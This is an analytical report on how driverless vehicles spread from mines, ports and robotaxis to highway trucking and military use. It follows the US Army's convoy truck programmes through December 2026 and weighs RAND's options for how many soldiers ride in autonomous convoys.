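Early Chinese figures also count some trucks that still had people in them. At the Heidaigou coal mine, safety officers left the cabs only in May 2023, according to China Daily's *Robots revolutionizing risky mining operations* (2025). If only trucks with empty cabs count, Heidaigou went driverless fifteen years after Codelco and more than two years after Waymo.

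Chinese sites have since become the largest. One mine runs 566 trucks on EACON's software. In 2024 CiDi put 56 driverless trucks among roughly 500 crewed vehicles at a coal mine in the north-west, which is much more like ordinary traffic than the early Australian sites were. EACON reports that its trucks now need over 20 percent less road width and can run over public 4G phone networks, so a mine has less to rebuild before it can start. The business is still young, and EACON lost 188.8 million yuan in the first half of 2026. In Australia, driverless and driverless-ready trucks make up well over 10 percent of haul trucks (Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*).

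### Robotaxis, from 2020

Alphabet's Waymo announced in November 2017 that its test cars were driving on public streets near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat, though at first an employee rode in the back. Griffin made his prediction five months later, so on the loosest reading it was already late. On the stricter rule used here, Waymo's start date is October 2020, when it opened rides without a safety driver to the public in Phoenix.

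By October 2026, Waymo was operating 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 American metropolitan areas (Herger, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, 2026). California had 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state data. Nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). The Chinese company WeRide had about 3,400 Level 4 vehicles in July, including buses and street sweepers as well as taxis (AutoTechInsight, *WeRide reports 73% rise in H1 2026 revenue*, 2026). Driverless taxis operate commercially in more than 20 cities worldwide (IEA, *Autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

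Waymo and WeRide together have about as many vehicles as all the world's mines have driverless trucks, and the mines' lead in numbers may not last another year. Waymo aims for 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), with an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The interim goal looks doubtful, because Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October and would have to double its fleet in ten weeks.

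### Oilfield roads and highways

Kodiak, a Californian company founded in 2018, makes software and sensors for heavy trucks. Since December 2024 its trucks have run without drivers in the Permian Basin for Atlas Energy Solutions, which supplies the sand that drillers pump into oil wells. By the end of September 2026, 37 customer trucks had done about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the company's new safety assessment. That averages about 88 truck-hours a day, the equivalent of fewer than four trucks running nonstop. The fleet was smaller at the start, so the current daily figure must be higher, but it is still far below that of a single large Chinese mine.

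Oilfield roads went driverless much later than mines because they were harder to adapt to the trucks. A mine can buy a complete system of trucks, software and radio for a few kilometres of road that it rebuilds to suit them. Oilfield roads stretch over a huge area to many well sites, and a sand supplier could hardly rebuild them all, so it needed trucks that could drive the roads much as they were. That is closer to highway trucking, which fits with the trucks coming from a highway company.

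Aurora was first on highways. In spring 2025 the Pittsburgh company began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, although the software still did the driving. Aurora's start counts under the table's rule, but its first period with an empty cab was short. Early in 2026 the company planned to introduce a new truck without the observer and to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. In October it expected 2027 revenues to be 150 percent above the level of late 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora sees ’27 revenues jumping 150% versus late this year* (2026). The article also reported that Volvo and its partners had started a service in Texas.

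Kodiak hadn't joined them by the start of December 2026. In September, Kodiak AI (2026) reaffirmed that it would begin driverless long-haul service by the end of the year, and its chief executive repeated the date to Hays (2026) in *Kodiak ready to 'pull the driver' and launch unsupervised driverless trucks*. On 1 December, Fisher (2026), in *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight*, still described the company as nearing its highway debut. Its first driverless highway customer is to be IKEA, on Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston, which Aurora also uses.

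### Ukraine's supply robots

Uncrewed ground vehicles first entered regular military supply in large numbers in Ukraine. Most are tracked or wheeled carriers about the size of a quad bike. They take ammunition, water, food and batteries over the last few kilometres to forward positions, and bring wounded soldiers back. Small attack drones have made that stretch too dangerous for crewed trucks, so the reason for using robots is the one Griffin gave, though drones cause more of the casualties than roadside bombs do.

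Ukraine's defence ministry aimed to supply about 15,000 ground robots in 2025, and it counted more than 9,000 supply and evacuation missions in March 2026, or about 300 a day along a front of some 1,200 kilometres. If each robot carried 250 kilograms per mission, a plausible load for machines of this size, they moved about 75 tonnes a day. The sixteen fuel trucks in the US Army planners' convoy carry close to 390 tonnes on one trip. Ukraine's robots have therefore replaced soldiers carrying supplies by pickup or backpack, while crewed trucks still haul most supplies to the points where the robots load.

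Officers put robots' share of deliveries to forward positions around the town of Pokrovsk in late 2025 at up to 90 percent. That figure covers only the last leg of delivery in one of the most heavily attacked sectors, so it can't be applied to front-line supply across Ukraine, much less to army logistics as a whole.

Soldiers in shelters steer most of these robots remotely, watching the camera picture and using a radio, satellite or mobile phone link that Russian forces try to jam. Some models can follow a recorded track or head back when the link drops, but the operator does nearly all the driving, which makes them Level 0 on SAE's scale. They save lives more than labour, because each robot still needs its own operator and people to load, repair and sometimes recover it.

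### Did closed routes lead to public roads?

Few companies took driverless technology from ports to mines to private roads to highways. ECT and Komatsu were using driverless vehicles commercially long before Waymo, but neither turned them into a road car. Waymo developed its system on public streets with safety drivers aboard. Port operators and early users of driverless mine trucks could keep strangers away from the vehicles, so the engineers had little reason to work on predicting what strangers will do, which takes up most of a robotaxi's software.

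Hu told Cooper that mines are in some ways the harder problem, because a driverless car has only to decide well for itself, whereas a mine needs good decisions for the whole fleet, such as who should queue, who may overtake a broken-down truck and which battery truck should charge first. This is a fair description of dispatching, though he is also selling the product. But dispatching is a different skill from predicting whether a child will step off the kerb, and it doesn't help a car do that.

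Kodiak comes closest to going driverless on closed routes first and public roads later, but it started with highway freight and a safety driver in every cab. Its first safety report, in 2020, covered ten trucks, all with safety drivers, and it still hauls highway freight that way for J.B. Hunt, Werner and other carriers. It first took the driver out in the Permian oilfield, and now plans to do the same on the highway. In the oilfield, Kodiak therefore learned less about driving than about running trucks with nobody in the cab. Someone else has to spot a soft tyre, talk to the people at the loading point and fetch a truck that has stopped.

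The oilfield work is weaker evidence about highway driving. CFi.CN describes it as nearly two years of experience with a low-speed fleet. A truck at highway speed needs more than five times as much road to stop as one at 40 km/h, so its sensors must recognise a stalled car that much farther away. More hours on slow roads would not test that. Kodiak seems to agree, since it will start highway runs only when its separate highway safety case is complete. The company put its readiness at 93 percent in September and 99 percent at the end of October.

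Highways also have some of the predictability of a closed route. S&P Global's *The global rise of autonomous trucks and last mile delivery* (2025) argues that freight trucks benefit from predictable, structured routes while robotaxis must cope with dense, unpredictable cities. Driverless highway trucks still came more than four years after robotaxis, so predictability can't be the only factor. A highway has fewer surprises than a city street, but a heavy truck at full speed has much less time to deal with each one, and it can't simply stop in its lane.

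Ideas now also pass from public roads to closed sites. In April and May 2026, EACON's prediction software ranked first in two contests based on Waymo's Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic scenes. Entrants predict where cars, cyclists and pedestrians will move next, and in one of the contests they predict how two of them will react to each other. This is of little use at a mine that keeps driverless and crewed traffic apart, but a mine that mixes 56 driverless trucks with 500 human drivers needs it constantly. The result does not mean that EACON could run a robotaxi, because predicting movements in a recording is only one part of driving.

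The Pentagon, whose races helped start the driverless industry, now also pays some of its companies to adapt their road technology for military use. In late 2022 Kodiak won an Army contract worth about $50 million to adapt its highway software to unmanned combat vehicles, and it used a Ford pickup as its test vehicle. Applied Intuition, a Silicon Valley company that sells simulation and driving software to carmakers, fitted an Army squad vehicle with self-driving software in 2025. Road software is good at detecting people and vehicles and has been used a great deal to control heavy trucks. But it also tends to depend on current maps, painted lanes and a working phone signal, which armies can't rely on having.

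### How the prediction fared

Griffin expected driverless vehicles to work first in places with few pedestrians and road signs, and he expected the Army to be the one using them. The first prediction had already been true for years when he spoke. Mines were running driverless trucks more than a decade before anyone could hail a driverless taxi, and driverless vehicles had been working on Rotterdam's quays for even longer. He was wrong about the Army, which was still comparing prototype convoy trucks in 2025, when Waymo had been selling rides for at least five years.

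Counting any unmanned cargo vehicle in a war zone would not make the second half of Griffin's prediction correct. The Army sent four small Lockheed Martin carriers to Afghanistan in 2011, and they could follow a soldier on foot. That was a trial, and if it counted, Griffin would have been predicting something that had happened seven years earlier. Ukraine's robots are a better candidate because ordinary units depend on them, but people steer them, and they came into wide use several years after Waymo's taxis.

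Closed-route vehicles went driverless before cars on public roads, but military convoys did not, because mine and port operators control their routes and armies don't. Codelco and ECT could shape a site around their vehicles, and they had a strong financial reason to do it. A convoy commander has at least as strong a reason, because soldiers' lives are at risk, but has to take the road as it is. Waymo also had to take the road as it was, but it went driverless before convoys did because it could practice for years on the same streets and choose which city to start in. An army can get that practice if it drives the same routes often enough in peacetime, but it can't choose where the next war will be.

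## Getting a convoy truck from demonstration to a unit

In 2014 the US Army had supply trucks that could follow one another without drivers, but by December 2026 it had still not issued any to an ordinary truck company for regular use. In between, it ran several successful demonstrations, put kits on 60 trucks, removed the kits and started over with new suppliers.

### Early demonstrations, 2014 to 2017

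In January 2014 Lockheed Martin and the Army's vehicle laboratory demonstrated a driving kit, the Autonomous Mobility Appliqué System (AMAS), at Fort Hood in Texas. The kit bolts onto a truck the Army already owns and leaves the normal controls in place, so a soldier can still drive. One part lets a computer work the steering, brakes and throttle, and the other holds the sensors and driving software. At Fort Hood, the trucks had to cope with staged pedestrians, oncoming traffic and stalled vehicles. That June, Lockheed Martin reported running convoys of up to seven vehicles at up to 40 miles per hour on a fenced government nuclear site in South Carolina. The trucks ran on closed routes at both sites, and the organisers decided what they would encounter.

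In 2016 the same laboratory took a small convoy onto Interstate 69 in Michigan. Drivers stayed in the cabs, and the trucks exchanged radio messages with equipment beside the highway. The trial mainly tested the radio link, so it is weak evidence about trucks with nobody aboard.

The US and British armies then ran a joint demonstration at Camp Grayling, a Michigan training ground, in November 2017. SAE International's *The CAN Bus* describes a British HX-60 truck leading two American trucks at 25 miles per hour with no human operating any of them, but does not make clear whether safety drivers sat in the cabs. The convoy was smaller and slower than Lockheed Martin's, and slower than the 35 miles per hour that US Army planners assumed for fuel convoys in Iraq. The demonstration followed three years of joint research on the "last mile" of supply, the stretch just behind the front.

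### Leader-Follower, 2017 to 2023

The next step was to give the trucks to soldiers. In 2017 the Army set up a programme called Expedient Leader Follower. It used Oshkosh's Palletized Load System (PLS), a ten-wheeled truck that carries about 16 tons and loads its own cargo platform. Robotic Research supplied the driving kits, which worked with government-owned software. Oshkosh won a $49 million award in 2018. Ten trucks were at Fort Bliss in 2019, and sixty more were planned.

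At that point the U.S. Army expected to buy the system in quantity. In its budget document *Family of Heavy Tactical Vehicles* (2019), the Army requested $5 million for fiscal year 2020 to complete safety and performance tests, reach a production decision and prepare for the first production run. One crewed truck would lead three to seven uncrewed trucks.

The Army scheduled a trial of 60 systems in two truck companies from September 2019 to December 2020, starting with training at Fort Polk in Louisiana, according to briefing slides from October 2019 (U.S. Army, 2019). Breaking Defense reported that by 2021 a single unit, the 41st Transportation Company, had received 60 systems. The trial ended in January 2023, two years late, according to *PM Force Projection* (Bruner, 2023), a briefing by the manager of the Army office responsible for the trucks.

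The Army never made the production decision. In May 2023 it told Breaking Defense that it was closing the programme and returning the trucks to the force as non-robotic vehicles. Robotic Research said it had received $53.1 million for the last 60 months of work. The Army would look for commercial driving kits instead of developing its own.

### On the road in Kuwait

Robotic Research, by then renamed RRAI and later Forterra, also took its automated PLS trucks to Kuwait, where the planners' fuel convoy begins. Over three weeks, its staff and a group of soldiers ran the trucks on military and civilian roads. In *Achieving Milestones*, the company's own account, Warner reports that the soldiers learned to operate the convoy in two weeks and then gave five demonstrations for three generals. Lieutenant General Pat Frank, who commanded US Army forces in the region, rode as safety driver in one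 of the trucks.

Warner gives no speeds, distances or number of trucks, and a company is unlikely to dwell on failures in front of generals. But he reports that driving on civilian roads highlighted the trucks' need to behave properly in civilian traffic. Griffin had argued that a supply truck in a war zone could do without those skills.

### The Autonomous Transport Vehicle System

The Army called its new programme the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System, or ATV-S. In December 2023 the Army and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, awarded $14.8 million to three firms, RRAI, Neya Systems and Carnegie Robotics, for four prototypes each. That is about $1.2 million a prototype, but the money also paid for engineering work, so the figure is a poor guide to the price of a production kit.

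*Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System* (Higgins, 2023) describes the Army's plan. The Army would compare the twelve trucks in demonstrations during fiscal 2024 and keep up to two firms. Each would supply two more trucks and go through formal Army tests. The winner would then build 35 more, for a total of 41, to equip the first unit.

The trucks can move in formation, follow a planned route from point to point, or be driven remotely by a soldier. Bruner told industry in February 2024 that one soldier would lead four driverless trucks, down from a maximum of seven in the 2019 plan.

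Major General Michelle Donahue, who ran the Army's logistics training and doctrine, expected truck companies to carry 50 percent more with the system. The Army reasons that a computer can drive without rest. But a soldier in the lead truck needs rest, so to keep moving, a convoy would have to replace that soldier along the way or run on planned routes with nobody in the lead truck.

The Army dropped Neya in autumn 2024 and kept Carnegie Robotics and Forterra, but did not announce the decision at the time. It became public at an industry conference on 25 February 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping*. Officials said the prototypes would take part in an exercise at Fort Irwin in California in March, and that soldiers of the 3rd Infantry Division in Georgia would also try them.

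### When the Army chose, and when the trucks are due

In spring 2026 the Army chose Carnegie Robotics, a Pittsburgh company, to provide the autonomy for its heavy logistics trucks. Defense Daily had reported the choice by 4 May, in *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*. On 18 May the Army announced that it intended to award a single ten-year production contract, according to MySetAside's copy of the notice, *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026). On 3 June it named Carnegie Robotics as the only firm invited to bid and gave it until 12 June to reply, according to SamSearch's copy, *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026). Such a contract sets terms for later orders but does not fix how many trucks the Army will buy.

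The reported delivery dates look inconsistent partly because the US government's fiscal year starts three months before the calendar year, so fiscal 2027 runs from October 2026 to September 2027.

| When the Army gave the date | What it promised | Due |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Production decision on Leader-Follower | After tests paid for in fiscal 2020 |
| March 2023 | 410 ATV-S systems | By fiscal 2029 |
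| February 2024 | First fielding | Fiscal 2026 |
| February 2025 | First fielding | Fiscal 2027 |
| Early 2026, before the choice | First prototypes in the field | Early fiscal 2028 (about October to December 2027) |
| Spring 2026, after the choice | Prototypes issued to a unit | Mid-fiscal 2027 (about March 2027) |

The last two rows describe the same step, and the last one replaces the one before it. Defense Daily's *Army To Pick Autonomy Provider For PLS Trucks This Summer* gave the later delivery date when the Army still expected to choose a firm in the summer, but the Army chose one in the spring. The earlier choice accounts for perhaps two to four months of the change, but the delivery date moved up by at least six. A smaller first batch may explain the rest. Under Higgins's plan, the winner would already have six trucks from the earlier phases, and the Army could issue those before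 the other 35 were ready.

The date to plan with is about March 2027 for prototypes, and trucks from the production contract will come later. The Army has missed both deadlines in the table that have passed, one for the Leader-Follower production decision and one for fielding in fiscal 2026.

### What held the trucks up

Officials have most often blamed the budget. In February 2025 Congress had not passed that year's defence spending bill, and the Pentagon was working under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that holds spending at the previous year's level. Donahue said that fielding would take 12 to 18 months, or 24 if the Army couldn't pay for the final choice between the two firms (Roaten, *Budget delays to impact US Army Autonomous Transport Vehicle system fielding*). Congress then extended the stopgap to the end of the fiscal year. Counting 24 months from her estimate gives February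 2027, which is close to the current plan.

That seems to confirm her warning, but the budget explains only part of the delay. Defense Daily's *Army Aims To Begin Fielding First Autonomous Logistics Trucks In FY ‘27* reported that the Army planned to choose the winner around April to June 2026, and it did so on time. Donahue's 18 months would have ended in August 2026, leaving only a few months after that choice to build trucks, finish testing and get the safety approval required before soldiers use a new vehicle. Her shorter estimate was probably too optimistic even with a normal budget. The stopgap funding delayed the programme by about a year at most.

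Changing programmes took more time. Soldiers finished the Leader-Follower trial in January 2023, and the Army chose its next supplier more than three years later. When DIU opened the new competition, it asked for firms that could convert 50 or more vehicles within 30 months of a contract award. The awards came in December 2023, and 30 months later, in June 2026, the Army was only asking Carnegie Robotics for a production bid.

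The Army did benefit from the time it spent. Bruner argued in 2023 that commercial industry was setting the pace and that new prototypes would bring in competition. The firm that built the Leader-Follower kits then lost to a rival, so the competition affected the result. The Army has not published the test results, so people outside it don't know whether the new trucks drive much better than the old ones.

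The kit works only on trucks that a computer can steer and brake electronically, which many older Army trucks don't allow. The new version of the truck, the PLS A2, comes ready for such kits, and Shephard's *US Army to receive Oshkosh's next-gen autonomy-ready trucks by December* reported a $95 million order for it. Janes reported that in January 2026 the Army paused its plan to replace the PLS with a new family of trucks. The pause gives Carnegie Robotics a stable truck to work on for now.

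The evidence that reliability off good roads was the problem is indirect. The Army didn't mention it when it closed Leader-Follower, but a programme that spends two extra years in trials just before production has usually run into technical trouble. The cut from seven followers to four also suggests a reliability problem, although commanders may have preferred smaller groups. In August 2025 the Army was still paying companies to fit self-driving kits to other vehicles, partly to assess how reliable commercial systems were, according to the U.S. Army's *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*.

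Donahue wants the trucks to handle "varied and unpredictable routes", which is much more than any of the early demonstrations showed. Neither Higgins nor Bruner gives a pass mark, such as a minimum number of miles between human takeovers, so an outsider can't tell how close the trucks are to being good enough. Poor reliability is still the most likely reason the 2020 production decision never came.

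Training doesn't seem to have been a serious obstacle. If Warner is right, soldiers can learn to run the convoy in two weeks, though those who did had company staff on hand. Doctrine, the Army's agreed way of using its equipment, is less settled. A truck unit needs to know who guards a stopped truck, who fetches it and what the displaced drivers do. In 2022 the Army's vehicle research centre was still working out with soldiers how to handle breakdowns.

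In February 2026 the Army opened a new office for its robots (John, 2026, *U.S. Army Activates CPE Mission Autonomy*). Its leaders, Gibbs and Keller, made it a principle to work out doctrine, training and staffing while a vehicle is still a prototype (*CPE Mission Autonomy Overview*, 2026). The change is sensible, but there is no sign that missing doctrine delayed the trucks before then. Doctrine would matter more once a unit has 41 trucks and no instructors from the manufacturer.

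### Whether to stop buying vehicles without autonomy

Luber and Navas hoped their ban on buying ground vehicles that lack autonomy would speed up adoption. Army trucks stay in service for decades, so the Army will have to either rebuild any truck it buys today that a computer can't steer or keep driving it by hand. A firm rule would also give companies a reason to invest, which twelve years of prototypes have not done.

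The Leader-Follower trucks are the best argument against the rule. If the Army had bought that system in large numbers in 2020, it would now own many kits that it had already judged worth replacing. Armies also need trucks every year, and a ban could leave units short if the software came late, as it repeatedly has.

The two sides are easier to reconcile if the Army buys the truck and the software separately. Electronic steering and brakes, wiring and mounting points are mature, and they cost less to build in at the factory than to add later. The driving software is improving quickly, and the Army can install it afterwards. Requiring every new truck to be ready for a kit would provide most of the benefit of a ban without committing the Army to one year's software. The PLS A2 already works this way. The requirement makes less sense for vehicles that rarely leave a base or that the Army will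 soon retire.

### Smaller vehicles in 2026

While units waited for the heavy truck, the American forces turned to smaller vehicles. The Army had already fielded the Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport, a remote-controlled vehicle that carries some of the load for soldiers on foot. Bruner reported in 2024 that deliveries to units would continue into fiscal 2025. This unmanned ground vehicle is in regular military use, but it is not a convoy truck.

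In June 2026, the Marine Corps signed a $20 million production contract with Overland AI of Seattle for about a dozen self-driving vehicles, due in about nine months, according to Seck (2026), in *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*. That is about $1.7 million a vehicle, probably including software and support. The vehicles will first carry supplies for a mobile air-defence system that shoots down drones.

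Byron Boots, Overland's chief executive, said on 29 June that his company was the first supplier of ground autonomy to hold its own US military production agreement. If he was right, Carnegie Robotics had not yet signed its contract by then. He would not confirm which model the agreement covers. The announcement showed Overland's ULTRA, which carries about 1,000 pounds and would need roughly 33 trips to move one PLS truckload.

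The Army's own small-vehicle projects are at an earlier stage:

| Project | Suppliers | Vehicles | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry Last Tactical Mile | Maren-Go, Overland AI, Forterra, Hendrick's Motorsports, American Rheinmetall, HDT | Four prototypes from each firm | Trial with an Army unit in early 2027 |
| Project Sustainment | AM General, American Rheinmetall, Carnegie Robotics, HDT, Stratom | Medium-sized supply robots | Prototype work after selection in August 2026 |

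The Infantry Last Tactical Mile program covers the ground between support units and the front line, where the robots would carry supplies forward and casualties back. The 2027 trial would inform a production decision, according to John (2026) in *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*. Several of the machines are adapted from vehicles already on sale. Overland's is a Polaris off-road buggy running Overland's software, according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program*.

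Project Sustainment covers deliveries of larger loads on dangerous routes. Molinelli (2026), in *US Army selects 5 for Project SUSTAINMENT*, reports that among the five firms it selected, the Army wanted perception software from Carnegie Robotics and a rugged vehicle from AM General. Defense Daily's *Army Picks Companies For New Autonomous Logistics, Breaching Prototyping Efforts* lists all five. The Army also plans to test supply robots in the cold at Camp Ripley, Minnesota (Peck, 2026, *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*).

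These projects follow the example of Ukraine's supply robots. A small vehicle is easier to approve and cheaper to lose, and it does most of its driving away from civilian traffic. But small vehicles don't change the long haul from port to depot, which the heavy trucks were meant to take over.

### Self-driving cars on Army bases

The Army is also trying driverless vehicles at home. In May 2026 it and DIU launched the Robotic Operations for Autonomous Delivery and Sustainment (ROADS) competition, with up to $30 million in prizes. It aims to replace some of the Pentagon's more than 150,000 ordinary cars, vans and trucks, many of which soldiers drive as an extra duty. According to *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026), five teams advanced to testing on bases: Applied Intuition, Forterra with May Mobility, Perrone Robotics, Overland AI with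 Gatik, and Bot Auto.

Five vehicles arrived at Fort Benning, Georgia, on 4 November. For the first few weeks, people drive them along approved routes to build maps. Self-driving tests with a safety driver aboard then run to the end of 2026. Only after that will the Army consider running the vehicles with no one aboard. The routes avoid the airfield, the ammunition supply points and the tactical compounds. The second test site is Fort Hood, Texas, where AMAS was tested in 2014.

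The Fort Benning project is much closer to how Waymo started than to how the Army developed its convoy trucks. The operator chooses a few mapped routes for the vehicles to repeat, and people stay aboard until the tests are done. But thousands of trainees move around Fort Benning every day, many on foot, so the software still has to handle pedestrians well. Forterra says soldiers will be able to order a ride by phone.

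Forterra also says it has fielded more than 250 autonomous systems for the Pentagon, including robotaxis at the Army hospital at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. That total probably includes test vehicles, such as the 60 Leader-Follower kits. If ROADS goes as planned, the Army could be running cars with nobody aboard on its bases in Georgia and Texas before it has a driverless supply truck in a war zone.

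### Australia and Britain

Other armies have had similar trouble. The Australian Army ran a leader-follower trial with Deakin University on public roads in Victoria in 2023. As in the Kuwait runs, the trucks drove in real traffic with full crews, including safety drivers in the automated trucks, and the purpose was to test the technology rather than to reduce the number of drivers.

Britain, which supplied the lead truck at Camp Grayling, moved to smaller vehicles sooner than the Americans. Its Project Theseus concentrated on the last mile, using drones and small ground robots, and the British Army bought a few six-wheeled Viking carriers from the engineering firm Horiba Mira to try out. The US Army appears to have gone furthest with heavy trucks, since it put 60 kits into one working truck company and kept them there long enough to learn from them. But the Army then went back to ordinary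 trucks, so in December 2026 its truck companies were no closer to running driverless convoys than its allies' were.

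## Choosing how many soldiers stay in the convoy and how the other trucks follow

The Army currently plans for one soldier to lead four driverless trucks. It could instead keep a soldier in every truck or take everyone out. The choice affects how many people are exposed to an ambush and who can help when the software gets stuck. The main public analysis is still the one Shawn McKay and his colleagues at RAND completed for the Army in 2020.

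### RAND's three options

Two soldiers normally ride in each of the Army's PLS supply trucks, according to Choi in *Automating Army Convoys*. RAND's researchers compared this with three other arrangements. In a "minimally manned" convoy, a crewed truck leads, and each automated truck behind it carries one soldier, who watches the road and takes over when the software can't handle a situation. In a "partially unmanned" convoy, no one rides in the trucks behind the leader. In a fully autonomous convoy, no one rides in any of the trucks, and staff in a control room can steer a truck remotely if its software fails.

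RAND's press release gives the percentage of soldiers that each option would take out of danger but no headcount, though a likely convoy can be worked out from the percentages. Henry describes the usual escort as four armoured vehicles, each with a driver, a commander and a gunner. If nobody rode in the trucks, those twelve people would still be on the road. RAND puts the reduction at 78 percent, so the twelve would be the remaining 22 percent of about 54 soldiers. The other 42 would fill 21 trucks, two to a truck.

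| Option | Soldiers removed | Soldiers left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 0 | 54 | none |
| One soldier in each following truck | 15 | 39 | 28% |
| Empty trucks behind crewed leaders | 20 | 34 | 37% |
| Nobody in any truck | 42 | 12 | 78% |

This headcount is an inference, but other figures support it. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Metal (Boots) On The Ground* reports RAND's finding that one soldier per truck would raise productivity per soldier by 38 percent, which is the gain if 39 soldiers do the work of 54. No smaller convoy produces all four percentages. The 21 trucks and four escort vehicles also add up to 25, the maximum for a march unit, which is the basic block of an Army convoy, according to Cheung, Mohammadi and colleagues (2021) in *Delivery of Healthcare Resources Using Autonomous Ground Vehicle Convoy Systems*.

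The 37 percent figure is surprisingly low. If each empty truck saves two soldiers, 20 fewer soldiers means that only ten of the 21 trucks are empty. *Autonomous Convoys* (Perry, 2021), a Canadian officer's paper that draws on the RAND study, offers another explanation. When an empty truck gets stuck, a driver has to climb out of an accompanying armoured vehicle and take the wheel. Perhaps 15 trucks are empty, which saves 30 soldiers, but ten of those soldiers still travel with the convoy as relief drivers. Either way, emptying the following trucks removes only five more soldiers than leaving one in each.

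### Who is still exposed

Even with no one in the trucks, the twelve escorts remain because someone has to protect the cargo. Henry suggests linking unmanned escort vehicles to crewed ones, which would reduce that number too. Ambulances and wreckers, which military convoys typically include, also need people.

The reduction looks smaller as a share of all Army casualties. Resupply caused about 10 to 12 percent of them, by the Army's historical estimate. If casualties fell in line with headcount, having one soldier per truck would prevent about 3 percent of the Army's total, and having no one in any truck would prevent 8 or 9 percent. At the 2007 rate for fuel convoys in Iraq, a brigade with a delivery every second day would have 1.3 fewer people killed or wounded a year with one soldier per truck, and 3.7 fewer with no one in the trucks.

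These estimates wrongly assume that everyone in a convoy runs the same risk. Supply trucks usually have little armour. C4ISRNET's *Oshkosh robot trucks could roll out to the Army by 2020* (2018) calculates that removing the crews from a seven-truck convoy would free 14 to 21 soldiers, who could then escort it in vehicles built to withstand roadside bombs. Just as many soldiers would be on the road, so a count of soldiers at risk would show no improvement, even though they would be better protected and more of them could shoot back.

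The percentages also depend heavily on the convoy. The planners' fuel convoy for Iraq had 48 people, 32 in sixteen fuel trucks and 16 in four gun trucks. With two crewed leaders and one soldier in each of the other 14 fuel trucks, 34 people remain, a cut of 29 percent, close to RAND's figure. If those 14 trucks are empty, only 20 people remain, a cut of 58 percent instead of 37. At the Army's present ratio of four followers to a leader, four fuel trucks would keep their crews and the other 12 would be empty, a cut of 50 percent.

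The convoy would need fewer soldiers if a protected vehicle led the trucks. The U.S. Army's *The Future is now at JRTC* describes a goal of three soldiers in one such vehicle, such as an armoured patrol truck, leading nine loaded PLS trucks with nobody in them. If RAND's four escort vehicles each led five or six trucks, the convoy would need only the twelve soldiers in them. That would achieve the full 78 percent without any truck that can find its own way. However, an escort vehicle can't easily turn off to fight an ambush with trucks following it.

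### The case for one soldier per truck

RAND recommended starting with one soldier in each following truck, as a step toward empty trucks. It judged the technology ready for city and highway driving as long as a person was there to take over. This also addresses McKay's worry that one stuck truck could expose the whole convoy, because the soldier can drive around an obstacle, a disabled vehicle or an ambush and then return to the route, as Army Times describes. If the truck is empty, a relief driver has to get out of an armoured vehicle and walk to it, possibly under fire. The drawback of keeping a soldier in each truck, Perry notes, is that more people sit in unarmoured vehicles for the whole trip.

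How often trucks get stuck therefore matters a great deal. The first leg of the planners' route out of Kuwait is 362 kilometres, so fifteen following trucks would cover about 5,400 kilometres between them. If each truck needed human help once every 1,000 kilometres, the convoy would need help about five times per trip. To need help only once every ten trips, the trucks would have to average about 54,000 kilometres between incidents. An army can measure this rate safely only with people in the cabs, and RAND's researchers wanted to use the one-soldier stage partly to collect experience for the unmanned one.

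The recommendation also depends on the difference between the two options being small. By RAND's numbers, keeping a soldier in each follower puts five more people at risk, out of 54, but gives every truck a driver who can take over immediately. In the fuel convoy it puts 14 more at risk, out of 48, which is much harder to justify. The more trucks one leader can manage, the weaker the case for soldiers in the followers.

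### The case against

A soldier in each truck is a poor safeguard in sudden emergencies. At the planners' average speed of 56 km/h, a truck travels 78 metres in the five seconds a soldier might need to look up, understand the problem and take the wheel. If a child steps into the road 60 metres ahead, the soldier would react too late, so the software has to handle emergency braking. The soldier is most useful when the truck has already stopped or when trouble is visible well in advance.

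Monitoring is also tedious. The Army already classes convoy driving as dull because the trips are long and monotonous, and watching software drive is likely to be worse. Henry warns that automation may give soldiers a false sense of safety. In a summary reprinted in *Automatización de columnas de vehículos militares*, RAND's researchers call human factors, meaning how well the equipment suits the person using it, the major technical drawback of their own proposal. They list three things to get right: how the truck's sensor picture reaches the soldier, warnings that use more than one sense, and communication with people outside. According to Perry, a soldier who rides all day needs a more detailed display than a relief driver who climbs in for a few minutes, so the one-soldier truck is harder to design in this respect.

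The convoy would also have fewer lookouts. With two people in a cab, one can drive while the other watches the roadside and shoots. In RAND's convoy, 15 of the 21 trucks would lose their second soldier, and the one who remained would have to watch both the software and the road. People are still better than software at spotting signs of an ambush or a buried bomb, such as loose trash, trodden grass or freshly dug earth, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Wants 70 Self-Driving Supply Trucks By 2020*.

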